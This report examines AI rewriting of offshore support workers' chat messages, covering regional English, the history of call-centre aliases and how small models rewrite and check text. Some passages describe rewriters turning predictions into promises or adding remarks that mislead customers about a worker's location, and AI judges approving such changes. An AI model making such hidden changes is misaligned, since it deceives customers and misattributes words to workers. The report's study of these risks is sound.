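# AI rewriting of support workers' English in customer chats, and whether customers should be told

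## Outsourced chat support and the kinds of rewriting

AI rewriting in customer support is the use of a language model to change a human worker's typed message before the customer reads it. The model corrects the grammar or replaces regional phrases with ones the customer would use. It is often a small language model, with up to a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it cheap and fast enough to run on the worker's computer or a company's own server. The practice matters most in offshore support, meaning customer service done in a different country from the customer's, usually by a contractor, because the worker and customer often write different kinds of English. People disagree about whether companies should tell customers about it.

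This report uses "support workers" for the people who answer customers because the industry's usual word, "agent", now also means an AI program that acts on its own.

### Who answers, and how employers measure them

Someone who opens a chat with an American bank or retailer may reach a support worker in Manila or Bengaluru who works for another company. Many companies began moving this work abroad in the late 1990s and early 2000s to cut costs, and the pay gap is still wide. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, gives monthly wages of about $243 to $1,948 in Philippine call centres, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

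The Philippines and India do much of the outsourced support work. The Philippine outsourcing sector employed 1.89 million people in 2025, according to *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the sector's trade association, which forecasts 1.94 million for 2026. Of the 2025 total, 1.68 million worked in contact centres and business processes. That category includes accounting, human resources and content moderation as well as customer support, so the number of people who answer customers is smaller, and IBPAP does not give it. North American buyers account for 65–70% of the business and European buyers for 15–20%. Contractors do 75–80% of the work, and foreign companies' own Philippine offices do the rest. The contact-centre association expects its part of the sector to reach 1.73 million workers in 2026, according to Manila Bulletin (2026).

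India's figures are less precise. Reuters' *Meet the AI chatbots replacing India's call-center workers* (2025) put the workforce at 1.65 million across call centres, payroll and data handling. The segment added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the two preceding years, down from 177,000 in 2021–22. Rediff's *Nasscom President Highlights AI's Transformative Role In India's BPM Sector* (2026) puts current revenue at close to $60 billion. It is hard to say how much of this work is chat. Entrepreneur India's *Non-Voice Roles Take Over Voice Roles in BPM Sector* (2025) summarises a staffing firm's report, which found that phone jobs made up only 26% of openings in Indian outsourcing, but the other 74% included back-office and technology work along with chat.

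Sources disagree about where employment is heading, partly because they count different things. Rogelberg cites an economist's claim that Philippine call-centre jobs nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. The association's series rises from 1.15 million to 1.89 million, but it covers the whole outsourcing sector, including software developers and animators. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, counts call-centre jobs worldwide and finds them 5.3% below their December 2023 peak, with eight straight quarters of year-on-year decline. Both trends can be true, since one country may gain jobs while the world total falls. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine planners' best-case target for the sector in 2028 is now 2.14 million workers, down from an original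 target of 2.5 million.

The work that remains may also be getting harder. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* that in South Africa, another growing outsourcing location, AI now handles the routine queries and leaves people with problems that take longer. A worker who used to tell customers when their parcels would arrive might now have to explain why a refund went to a closed account, which takes more writing and leaves more room for mistakes in wording.

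Employers track speed and customer satisfaction. They measure speed by handling time, which is the number of minutes a worker spends on a conversation, usually including the notes afterwards. A related measure is the number of issues a worker resolves per hour. For satisfaction, they use the ratings customers give when a chat closes. Workers who stop to polish their sentences increase their handling time, but they may get lower ratings if they don't. Rewriting software appeals to managers because it polishes a sentence in a second or so, which seems to avoid both problems.

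### Error and regional English

People who learned English as a second language make mistakes in it, but much of what an American would notice in a message from Bengaluru is not a mistake. Indian and Philippine English are regional varieties with their own vocabulary, spelling and grammar, as British and American English are. According to a San José State University guide, the rules of Indian English are no less stable than those of American or British English, and interference from a speaker's first language does not always explain the differences between Indian and American usage.

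A workable test for an error is whether an educated reader in the writer's own country would correct the sentence. Such readers in Delhi, Manila and Chicago would all correct "Your refund have arrived," but those in Delhi would accept "We have preponed your appointment." To prepone something is to move it to an earlier time. Merriam-Webster notes that the word has been in use for over a hundred years, appears in official and professional writing, and is not slang.

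Other ordinary phrases work the same way. "Revert" can mean "reply", as in "please revert to me with the information". The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary marks this sense as Indian English, according to Visual Thesaurus' *Let's Prepone the Tiffin*. "Do the needful" means to do whatever is necessary. Shashi Tharoor, the Indian politician and writer, defended it in the Khaleej Times as an old British expression that Indians kept using after the British stopped, much as Americans kept "fall" and "gotten". He argued that a phrase is legitimate if enough people find it useful.

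The example most obviously relevant to a support desk comes from Philippine English. According to *6 more English words that only make sense in Filipino*, Filipinos say "for a while" when putting someone on hold, to mean "one moment, please". An American who reads "for a while" in reply to "can you check my order?" will expect a long wait.

Dictionaries have been recording these varieties for some time. The Oxford English Dictionary's March 2025 update included "CR", short for "comfort room", meaning a toilet (*11 Filipino words added to Oxford English Dictionary*, 2025). Oxford University Press' *10 highlights from the March 2026 Oxford English Dictionary update* (2026) lists the Philippines among the sources of further additions. Danica Salazar, an executive editor of the dictionary, has recommended ways to use its Philippine entries in the country's classrooms (*From Dictionary to Classroom*,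 2025).

People still disagree about which expressions are errors and which belong to a regional variety of English, and even a single author can be inconsistent. Brians (2016), in *prepone*, an entry on a Washington State University website, calls the word logical and handy but lists it as a common error. The Filipino list also treats a regional phrase as an error, giving "to be fair" as the correct form of the Philippine phrase "in fairness". A developer who builds a grammar corrector from American usage guides will therefore probably make it replace some Indian and Philippine English too, perhaps without intending to.

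These phrases also differ in how hard they are to understand. Brians warns that "prepone" will baffle people who do not know the dialect. "Revert" and "for a while" can be worse, because the customer recognises the words but misunderstands them. Someone who reads "we will revert on your subscription by Friday" might expect the company to undo a change. Replacing such phrases helps the customer understand. But most Americans can work out "do the needful", so replacing it mainly removes a sign that the writer is Indian. A single software setting may make both kinds of change, but a reason for making one does not necessarily justify the other.

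### From spell-check to chatbot

Here is an invented draft, meaning the text a support worker typed before any model changed it: "Our driver have preponed your delivrey to Tuesday. Kindly revert if nobody will be home." The table shows what different kinds of help would do with it for an American customer.

| Kind of help | What the software does | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-check | Fixes misspelled words | "Our driver have preponed your delivery to Tuesday. Kindly revert if nobody will be home." |
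| Fluency correction | Fixes errors in grammar, spelling or phrasing | "Our driver has preponed your delivery to Tuesday. Kindly revert if nobody will be home." |
| Locale adjustment | Replaces correct English of one region with that of the customer's | "Our driver has moved your delivery up to Tuesday. Please reply if nobody will be home." |
| Suggested reply | Composes a message for the worker to use, edit or ignore | "Good news! Your package will now arrive on Tuesday. Will someone be home?" |
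| Translation | Turns a draft in Hindi or Tagalog into English | English sentences that the worker never wrote |
| Chatbot | Answers the customer with no worker involved | Whatever the model composes |

Fluency correction and locale adjustment are both rewrites because the worker decides what to tell the customer and the model changes only the wording. With a suggested reply, the model also proposes the content, so it can get facts about the delivery wrong as well as the English. The worker only judges the message, or just clicks to send it. Translation is harder to classify because it changes every word but leaves the worker in charge of the content. It also differs from the other kinds in that a worker who reads no English cannot check the result.

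Real support desks mix these tools. Customer-service workers in India told Reuters about tools that suggest responses and bots that handle nearly all routine queries alone. LimeChat, a Bengaluru company that makes such bots, told Reuters that its bots handled 70% of its clients' customer complaints. Its co-founder said many standard bots hand over to a person when a customer gets angry. A conversation in a single chat window can therefore begin with a chatbot, then pass to a support worker who pastes in a suggested reply and types two sentences that an AI rewriter tidies.

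### Who approves the new version

A company that installs a rewriter has to choose between reviewed and automatic rewriting. In reviewed rewriting, the support worker sees the model's version and chooses whether to send it. In automatic rewriting, the model's version goes to the customer without the worker's approval.

Suppose the model mistakenly changes "preponed" to "postponed". A worker who reviews the text can catch the error, because they know the driver moved the delivery earlier. If the rewrite is sent automatically, the customer reads that the delivery will be late and plans accordingly. The worker may find out only when the customer complains about the delay or quotes a phrase the worker never typed. Software that shows the worker what it sent can prevent some of this, though the customer will already have read the message.

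Workers need time to review rewrites properly. Someone with three chats open and a handling-time target will tend to approve whatever appears, especially if the last fifty rewrites were fine. A worker with weaker English, whose drafts the model changes most, may also be less able to notice subtle changes in the rewrite. If the software shows a preview but sends the new version after a few seconds unless the worker stops it, the rewriting is automatic rather than reviewed, because the worker doesn't have to approve it.

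Workers who can reject a rewrite adopt the wording they send, roughly as someone who signs a letter adopts a secretary's phrasing. When rewriting is automatic, the company sends sentences in the worker's name that the worker may never have seen, and the customer's rating of those sentences goes on the worker's record.

### Four things the customer may not know

Arguments about whether companies should "tell the customer" often run together four separate facts:

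- A model altered the words. Telling the customer that a model wrote or altered what they read or hear is AI disclosure.
- The support worker is in a particular country. Telling the customer which one is location disclosure.
- A human is, or is not, there at all.
- Another company's software processes the chat.

Each can be true without the others. A support worker in Ohio may use an automatic rewriter while one in Manila types unaided. If a retailer runs its own chatbot on its own servers, no human is present and no outside firm sees the text. A small language model on the worker's computer can rewrite messages without sending the conversation anywhere, but a cloud rewriter sends a copy, perhaps including the customer's name and address, to whoever operates the model. Even without AI, a contractor's staff and systems handle the chat in most Philippine outsourcing, which many customers presumably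 do not realise.

Evidence that customers care about one of these facts does not show that they care about another. In a 2024 survey of Indian consumers by the consultancy EY, cited by Reuters, 78% preferred online platforms that provide human support. That is a reason to tell people when they are talking to a bot, but it is little evidence of whether they mind AI correcting a human's grammar. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill in the United States, which The Straits Times lists among efforts to discourage offshoring, is based on a concern about where the work is done. A customer who shares that concern would not learn the worker's location from a notice about AI.

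Customers guess at these facts from the language itself, and the guesses are unreliable. Reuters tested Neha, a voice bot at an advertising agency in Bengaluru that speaks near-flawless English with an Indian accent, so an Indian turn of phrase no longer shows that a person is on the other end. Locale adjustment makes it harder to guess where a worker is, because changing "do the needful" to "take care of it" removes a clue to their location. Indian call centres sought a similar effect with Western aliases and accent training before language models existed. A customer can get the wrong idea of the worker's location even if the message contains no false statement about it, and a label reading "AI helped write this message" would not correct that idea.

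## Indian call centres that trained staff to pass as local

Before software could adapt support workers' English, Indian call centres trained workers to do it themselves. *1-800 worlds*, an ethnography of call-centre workers in the city of Pune, traces the practice to 2000–2001, when multinational companies began teaching young Indians to hide their location and local time. Call-centre employment in India rose from 30,000 in 2001 to 65,000 in 2002, according to trade-association figures in The Seattle Times' *Microsoft's call-center business in India gets an American accent* (2004).

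These workers answered phones, so much of their training dealt with accent, which has no role in a chat. But trainers also changed workers' vocabulary and grammar, which is closer to what an AI rewriter does. Companies wanted customers to understand the workers without noticing that the workers were in India, and a single lesson often served both purposes.

### New names and invented hometowns

New workers usually needed a new name. According to the Los Angeles Times' 2004 report *A Crash Course on Irate Calls*, Arjun became Aaron and Sangita became Susan. Whether workers changed their names depended on how the originals sounded to Americans. Dexter Fernandes kept his, while his colleague Aarti Angelo, who sold long-distance phone plans for AT&T, became Lisa James.

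According to Voice&Data, an Indian trade magazine, workers practised understanding foreign accents, learned to reduce the influence of their first language on their accent, and took training in "reduction of Indianisms". Grammar and sentence construction took longer to teach. In the terms of AI rewriting, removing Indianisms is locale adjustment and correcting grammar is fluency correction. Trainers also taught American expressions. The School for Advanced Research's *Aneesh Aneesh*, a profile of a sociologist who studied call centres, describes a trainee called Tim White who has learned the word "geek" and knows what a boulevard and a credit history are.

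Workers also studied their customers' daily lives. They learned the names of American sports teams, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. They kept up with the customer's local news and weather, De Troyer (2013) writes in *Westernizing the workforce. But at what cost to the workers?*, a review of a book on the industry. At Sutherland Global Services, a New York outsourcing company, a Los Angeles Times reporter watched a trainer stop the film *Catch Me If You Can* every 30 seconds to ask questions about pancakes, chequebooks and divorce. Knowing such things could keep calls short. If a worker didn't know what "a ballpark figure" meant, a 15-minute call might take half an hour, and one of Sutherland's clients received 250,000 calls a month.

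When customers asked "where are you?", some workers avoided the question and others lied. Amith Shetty, who took orders for products advertised on television, said he wasn't allowed to tell them. Fernandes and Angelo were told to say they were students in Salt Lake City. De Troyer describes trainees who had to invent a family in Illinois or somewhere similar, including grandparents and aunts. Unlike knowing the weather in Chicago, which helps a worker make small talk, inventing relatives there only helps to hide where the worker is.

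Employers had a commercial reason to hide where their staff were. CFO cites a BenchmarkPortal survey in which 65% of American consumers said they would change their buying behaviour if they learned that a company used an offshore call centre. Respondents may not have acted as they said, and the figure doesn't show how many would have stopped buying altogether. Still, American companies were cutting their labour costs by 75% by moving the work to India, and a survey result like this would have made them nervous about telling customers where the call centres were.

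### What trainers meant by "neutral"

Many trainers said they taught "neutral" English. The sociologist A. Aneesh disputed the term when he applied for a job as an accent trainer in Gurgaon, near New Delhi, in 2005. As he recounts in *Imperial Neutrality* (2008), his interviewer, a senior trainer called Payal, asked him to drop his American accent and speak neutrally. He told her that no accent was neutral and that hers was Indian. She replied that Indian English was global English, neither American nor British. They argued for an hour, and he didn't get the job.

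Others in the industry defined a neutral accent differently. Jahnavi Bora, who answered calls in New Delhi as Ruby Anderson, told The Tribune (2003) that British English had a neutral accent, similar to the Indian one. A trainer in the same article defined neutral speech as speech without "regional biases". Payal meant something similar. An Indian listener might not be able to tell which part of the country she came from, but Aneesh pointed out that an American would still hear an Indian accent.

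The linguist Claire Cowie's early research dealt with attitudes to accents in the Indian call-centre industry, according to her University of Edinburgh profile. Later, in *Phonetic convergence towards American English by Indian agents in international service encounters*, Cowie and Pande (2017) investigated whether workers drift towards American pronunciation simply by talking to Americans. They note that workers typically don't already have the customer's accent, so they can't just switch to it as they might to a more formal tone. Nielsen (2023), in *Global Place and Neutral Articulation*, describes language training around Delhi that industry professionals still label "neutral" and "global".

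According to Hegde's *Transnational Rhythms of Work* (2019), Aneesh's book *Neutral Accent* (2015) describes workers who learned an accent that supposedly belonged to no particular place while also learning to imitate their American customers. These goals conflict, since an American accent belongs to a place. Written English has the same problem, because a rewriter must choose between "colour" and "color", so a "neutral English" setting would produce some region's English.

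### Strain and pride

*Who's On the Line?* (Poster, 2007) draws on more than eighty interviews and research at three Indian call centres that served American firms. Managers asked employees to adopt another nationality as part of the job, a practice Poster called "national identity management".

*Phone Clones* (Mirchandani, 2012) draws on one hundred interviews with workers in Bangalore, Delhi and Pune. Mirchandani treats a caring, responsive self as part of the service, so workers had to seem sincere while pretending to be someone else. The chapter on language training is subtitled "the making of the deficient worker". According to De Troyer's review, trainers also presented Indian culture as backward.

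Aneesh interviewed fifty workers and managers and worked for several months at a company he calls GoCom, which sold mortgages and mobile phone connections to Americans and Britons. He trained with eight men and five women who had recently left college. They sang and joked during breaks but suffered in the lessons, where they kept calling the pretend customer "sir" despite the trainer's warnings. Aneesh explains that people might respect him for correcting their Hindi but would probably feel humiliated if he corrected their English, because English is a mark of class and success in India. Software that corrects messages privately might spare workers some of that embarrassment, but it might also remind them many times a day that their English isn't good enough.

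Aneesh took the job partly because managers had become less willing to give interviews. He told Gershon (2015), in *Aneesh on the publication of his new book, Neutral Accent*, that once he worked beside people, he realised his earlier interviewees had made the work sound better than it was. Poster's and Mirchandani's interviews may therefore understate the strain. But Aneesh has his own slant. He agreed with Gershon that his book could be read as an argument against neutrality, and Murty (2015), in a review of *Neutral Accent*, complains that it presents only a fraction of his data.

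Some workers were proud of their skill. Varma's *India wiring out* describes fieldwork in the summer of 2006 at two centres in Bangalore and New Delhi. Sunil, a 22-year-old whom customers knew as Sam, had won several awards and could switch between Texan and Californian accents on command. He dreamed of visiting California but thought he would lose his job if he went. His senior managers kept their Indian names and accents and travelled to the United States on business. Americans could evidently do business with people who sounded Indian, at least when those people were senior managers.

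Workers differed in how much of their work identity they kept off the phone. De Troyer says workers had to use their false names even with colleagues, whereas Varma heard workers use their real names except on calls or in front of visiting American supervisors. *Identities on call* (2013) reports that some workers chose to bring parts of their work identity into their private lives. But researchers who studied two centres in Noida, near Delhi, concluded in The Conversation's *Offshore call centre work is breeding a new colonialism* that employees partly lost their own identity in trying to pass for Westerners.

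### When customers found out

Customers often guessed that the staff were not local. Shetty told the Los Angeles Times that they then became "slower, patronizing" and spelled out simple names such as John. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many assumed that the Indian staff were Arabs and treated them worse. Shetty handled about 100 calls a day, and five to ten abusive ones were enough to wear a person down.

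The abuse continued after the recession of the late 2000s. Deccan Herald reported on research at two outsourcing firms by Sweta Rajan-Rankin of the University of Kent. Customers accused workers of stealing jobs when they suspected the workers were Indian. One young woman from Hyderabad wept in the washroom after calls, then returned to her desk and resumed her American identity.

These reports come from workers and the people who studied them, so they show how customers behaved but not exactly what angered them. Some may have resented the deception. But the customers in Rajan-Rankin's study objected to outsourcing, and they would presumably have become angry sooner if workers had said where they were. Passing as local served the employer, but when it worked it also protected workers from racist customers.

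Other customers disliked the put-on accent. Sharad Kumar, a call-centre supervisor at Dell, said in an interview published by the Royal Geographical Society that his American course had taught him to roll his r's, but many callers told him to stop putting on the accent and speak in an Indian one.

### The case for the training, and why some firms avoided it

One defence of aliases is that they are like stage names. Actors and novelists use invented names without wronging anyone, and a customer with a broken computer doesn't need to know the technician's real name. Some workers seem to have enjoyed choosing their aliases; Shetty took "Andrew" from a favourite novel. This defence is reasonable for a name like "Andrew", but not for "I'm a student in Salt Lake City", which is a false answer to a customer's question. The comparison also assumes that workers are free to refuse an alias, but the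 fieldwork describes aliases as a job requirement.

The other defence is that workers gained a skill they could sell. Kumar, who earned about £450 a month, had taken courses in American, British and Australian English and said that "English can get you the whole world here." Aneesh says call-centre workers learned skills they couldn't take to any other industry. Each is probably right about part of the training, because clear spoken English helps in many Indian jobs but practice in posing as someone who grew up in Illinois doesn't.

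Early call centres also learned that passing as American did not make up for poor service. At first they gave workers American names and told them to watch *Friends*. Workers then stayed silent when they didn't understand a customer, or promised to call back and didn't. Customer satisfaction fell sharply, and some American clients moved the work back to the United States. The centres responded with longer courses on showing empathy and saying no. These courses improved the conversations, but the Los Angeles Times still described the trainees as learning to fake being American.

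Some employers rejected parts of this practice. Payal's company wanted its trainers to sound Indian, or at least what she considered neutral. The Indian firm Indus Net Technologies says in *Outsourcing Service with Identity and Dignity* that it never asks employees to use false names, partly because living under another identity is depressing. It says some companies use aliases to hide staff turnover as well as location, since a client who always deals with "Susan" may not notice when the employee using that name leaves. The firm was advertising its own honesty, but it had little reason to invent the detail about turnover. It is hard to tell how many other companies gave up aliases or why.

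### From trained workers to software

Sutherland's course in culture and voice lasted three weeks, and the company lost 40% of its staff each year. Some competitors replaced everyone within a year, so they kept paying to train new people. A company that installs an AI rewriter can give a new worker American phrasing on the first day, and it still has the rewriter when the worker leaves.

However, the course also taught workers to understand Americans, and a rewriter that changes only outgoing messages doesn't help with that. It might change a worker's "approximate amount" to "ballpark figure", and the worker could then be confused when the customer repeats the phrase. Because the software can make workers seem to understand English better than they do, customers may stop making allowances for them.

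Software can also spare workers the effort of changing their accents. Kartikeya Kumar, who worked in Gurgaon for the outsourcing company Teleperformance, had tried to lose his Indian accent by copying dialogue from Marvel films and singing Metallica songs. In 2023, his employer introduced software that altered his accent during calls, according to the Washington Post's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025). Mirchandani has warned that such tools could make customers more racist, because putting an app between customer and worker further dehumanises the worker, and because the app will make mistakes (Screenshot's *Startup uses AI to remove call centre workers' accents*).

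Fernandes and Angelo could not tell customers they were in Salt Lake City without knowing that they were lying. They could hate the lie, dodge the question or quit, as many of their colleagues did for various reasons. Automatic rewriting in a chat doesn't require the worker's cooperation. If the software doesn't show workers the final message, someone in Bengaluru could type "do the needful" for years without learning that customers never see the phrase.

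## How a small language model rewrites a support worker's message

Suppose a support worker in Pune is helping a customer in Leeds and types, "Kindly revert with your order number. We will prepone the delivery, it should reach by Tuesday." A rewriting tool processes this draft in several steps before the customer sees it. A language model only rewrites the text. Ordinary software identifies which English the customer uses, hides private details from the model, checks the model's version and keeps a record.

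No company seems to have published a full account of a small model that rewrites support workers' English for English-speaking customers, but two have described similar systems. Grab's *Improved translation experience with cost efficiency* explains how the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company uses its own small models to translate chats between drivers and passengers. *Cultural Transcreation with LLMs as a new product* (Silva, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool at Unbabel, a translation company, that uses a large model, GPT-4, to rewrite support workers' English emails to suit Japanese, Korean or Chinese manners. Another model then translates the emails.

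### From draft to sent message

The software first identifies the customer's locale, meaning their region and its conventions for spelling and vocabulary. Grab's engineers originally relied on each phone's language setting, but many drivers with phones set to English wrote in other languages. The engineers now run each message through a free language detector that gives a confidence score, and they send doubtful messages to a paid translation service. Malay and Indonesian are hard to tell apart, so the engineers also use the country of the booking. Drivers are almost always local, so apparent Malay from a driver in an Indonesian city is probably Indonesian.

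A support desk has equally simple evidence of which variety of English a customer uses. A delivery address in Leeds is a better guide than a chat in which the customer has typed only "hi, where's my parcel". The address can mislead, for example if the customer moved there from Mumbai last year and also uses the Indian English word "prepone".

Next, the software masks the message by replacing names, prices and order numbers with placeholders. The model receives something like "Hello NAME_1, we have refunded PRICE_1", and the software puts the real details back afterwards. Unbabel's tool anonymises each email before GPT-4 processes it. Masking keeps personal details away from whoever runs the model and prevents the model from changing a digit in an order number. But it removes information the model may need. If the placeholders hide whether the customer ordered one lamp or three, the model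 may choose wrongly between "lamp" and "lamps".

The model then receives the masked draft with an instruction. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how people write to AI assistants, instructs the model to return only the rewritten message and not to add or infer anything that is not in the original. Its prompt also has a setting that returns the message unchanged, which a support tool needs too because many drafts are fine as they are. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) uses an instruction closer to locale adjustment, in which a model converts questions from other varieties of English into Standard American English while preserving their intent. The converted text goes to another model, so an awkward phrase matters less than it would if a customer read it.

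After the model answers, the software checks the result. Grab's engineers found that their small models sometimes changed numbers, which could be part of a price, an address or a phone number. They added a program that checks whether each number, symbol and emoji appears as many times in the translation as in the original. If the counts differ, the program discards the translation and uses the paid service. A rewriter can fall back more cheaply on the worker's own draft, which the customer can at least partly read.

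The tool now either shows its version to the worker or sends it. Either way, it should log the draft, the model's version and the message that went out. Unbabel stored the original, the rewrite and the translation of each email in its pilot to judge their quality. Such a log would also let a supervisor check whether a promise of delivery on Tuesday came from the worker or the model. But logs also contain customers' personal details, which is a reason to keep them briefly or not at all. Language IO, which sells translation software to support desks, advertises "Zero Data Retention" for its email product. A client that wanted evidence for a later dispute would presumably have to store its own copies.

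### Four versions of one message

The draft from Pune could reach the customer in Leeds in any of these forms:

| Version | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| A | "Kindly revert with your order number. We will prepone the delivery, and it should reach by Tuesday." |
| B | "Please reply with your order number. We will bring the delivery forward, and it should arrive by Tuesday." |
| C | "Please reply with your order number. We will bring the delivery forward, and it will arrive on Tuesday." |
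| D | Version B, followed by "Enjoy the bank holiday. We could all do with one after this weather!" |

Version A is fluency correction. The draft's only clear error is a comma joining two sentences, which the model fixes by adding "and". Version A keeps "reach" without an object because it is common in Indian English, though it may look wrong to a reader in Leeds. The customer still has to work out what "revert" and "prepone" mean.

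Version B is locale adjustment, and it makes the message easier to understand without changing what the worker meant.

Version C reads just as smoothly but makes two further changes. The worker promised to move the delivery but only predicted when it would arrive. Version C turns that prediction into a promise, so if the parcel arrives on Wednesday, the customer has a broken promise in writing that appears to come from the worker. Version C also replaces "by Tuesday" with "on Tuesday", so a customer who takes Tuesday off work could miss a driver who comes on Monday.

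No sentence in Version D is plainly false, but a British reader will assume that the writer is in Britain. Twenty years ago, a Salt Lake City backstory similarly misled customers about where call-centre workers were. A model might add such a remark if instructed to sound like a friendly British colleague. A rule against adding anything, like the one in *Mind the Gap*, would forbid it, but models do not always follow their instructions.

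All four versions would pass Grab's number check because none contains a numeral. A limit on length might stop version D. Version C is about as long as the draft, names the same day and has good grammar, so only a comparison of meaning would stop it. The European Union's AI transparency rules also distinguish light editing from changes to meaning.

### Meaning drift and how to measure it

Meaning drift is a change that rewriting makes to the claims, requests or promises in a message. It can happen even when the instruction mentions only grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's feedback and one of five instructions, which ranged from expanding the essay to fixing surface errors without changing the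 content. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. The grammar edit turned this doubt into a firm claim with a condition by dropping "perhaps" and adding "until we can implement them efficiently".

Abdulhai and colleagues measured drift across all the essays using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the meaning changed. The models' revisions moved further from the drafts than the students' own revisions did, and all in much the same direction. The experts' feedback may explain part of this, since it covered claims and evidence as well as wording and could have led the models to change the content too. Essays also give a model more opportunity to change the meaning than a two-sentence message does.

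Embeddings are probably too imprecise for support messages. "It should arrive by Tuesday" and "it will arrive on Tuesday" have nearly the same topic and vocabulary, so their embeddings (lists of numbers) would be close together, even though only the second is a promise.

Another method is to ask a second model whether the rewrite means the same as the draft. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well such AI judges work. He changed the meaning of one sentence in each of 80 passages, for instance turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the altered passage preserved the original's meaning. He then had a model reword everything except the altered sentence and asked the judges again. Finally, he gave them the same reworded passages with a short checklist of what to compare: factual claims, qualifications, negation, certainty,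 frequency, scope and causes. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

| AI judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A judge that can detect "should" changing to "will" in an otherwise untouched message may miss the same change when the model has also replaced "kindly", "revert" and "prepone". A judge can also detect a change and still approve the rewrite, as DeepSeek did with one reworded passage when it described the shift from "often" to "always" as minor.

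The checklist takes little work to use, and a support desk could add a line to it about dates and promises. But with the checklist, GLM also rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed, and a judge that raises many false alarms will slow the workers it is supposed to help. The rewording also introduced other possible changes of meaning in 20 of the 24 passages that Kaliutau reviewed by hand, so the conditions differed in more than the planted change. His passages ran from 47 to 262 words. Most chat messages are shorter, so a changed word should be easier to find in them.

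Unbabel's pilot gives a rough idea of how often rewrites fail in real support work. Over three weeks, the tool rewrote about 300 emails for three client companies. Silva and colleagues judged that about 8% did not suit the customer's culture and found no critical errors. The usual faults were unnatural expressions, poor word substitutions, and greetings and closings in the wrong format. However, the company was judging its own product, and a rewrite that suits the customer's culture can still contain a factual error, such as the wrong day.

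People can also check samples by hand. Typewise's *AI powered customer support at scale*, a guide from a company that sells support software, names meaning drift as a risk and recommends that a human always review messages about refunds or legal matters. It also suggests back-translation, which means translating a message back into its original language and comparing the two. That works for a message in Japanese but does little for one written in English from the start. For English, a simple program could flag any rewrite that drops a word like "should", "may" or "about". It would raise many false alarms, but it would stop version C before it reached Leeds.

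### Why companies might choose a small model

Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, set the upper limit for small models at ten billion parameters, somewhat higher than the few billion that would suit a worker's computer. They prefer small models to large ones for reasons of cost, delay and privacy, since large models usually run on another company's servers. Delay matters especially in a chat, because a worker with a handling-time target will not wait long for help with every message.

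Rewriting is also easier than answering, because the worker has already read the customer's question, looked up the order and decided what to say. Cooray and colleagues compared how well nine small models and three large commercial ones answered questions in long customer-service conversations. Some of the small models came close to the large ones, while others lost track of what the customer had said earlier. A rewriter that handles one message at a time mostly avoids that problem. *David vs Goliath* (Joglekar and Yarullin, 2025), by engineers at the support-software company Intercom, tests whether small models with extra training can match much larger ones on narrow tasks.

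The best figures on savings come from a related system. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its own model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service. The typical delay before a reply fell by 27.7%, and the cost of running the model fell by 70.5% per order. Meituan's model has 31 billion parameters and talks to customers itself, so these figures do not apply directly to a rewriter, but one a tenth of that size would presumably be faster and cheaper still.

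Google's Chrome browser has built-in tools for rewriting and proofreading, which use a model that runs on the worker's own computer. *Client-side translation with AI* (Baheux and Klepper, 2024) lists the hardware these tools need: 22 GB of free storage, plus either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a computer with 16 GB of memory and four processor cores. Many office computers meet those requirements, but the cheapest ones in a large call centre may not. A company that owns thousands of them might prefer to run one model on a central server.

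A larger model isn't always better at the job. When Unbabel compared three models, it chose the older GPT-3.5 over two versions of GPT-4 for Japanese.

### Training one on pairs of sentences

A small model tends to rewrite badly as released, and the usual remedy is fine-tuning, or extra training for one task. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Microsoft model with 3.3 billion parameters. They had a much larger model, GPT-5-Chat, rewrite short texts from public slide presentations, which gave them 93,000 pairs of originals and good rewrites.

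During training, the model receives an original message and predicts its rewrite one word fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the fragment in the good rewrite more probable. After training on enough pairs of originals and rewrites, the model produces similar rewrites for new messages.

Adjusting all 3.3 billion parameters would be expensive, so Tadimeti and colleagues used a shortcut called LoRA. Each layer of a language model contains large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table W as it is and learns two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

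W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, ordinary training adjusts 9 million numbers. LoRA adjusts 192,000 at the researchers' setting, where B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers use a minimal prompt, which saves a little time on each message. They had begun with long prompts full of examples, which suit large models but made Phi Silica perform worse.

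GPT-5-Chat then graded rewrites of about 1,000 new texts, with 5 as the top score. Fine-tuning raised the small model's average score from 4.75 to 4.92 for preserving meaning and from 4.27 to 4.76 for avoiding invented content. GPT-5-Chat's own rewrites scored 4.94 and 4.79. In direct comparisons, GPT-5-Chat still chose its own version 64% of the time. Because GPT-5-Chat both wrote the training examples and graded the results, the scores partly measure how closely the small model imitates it.

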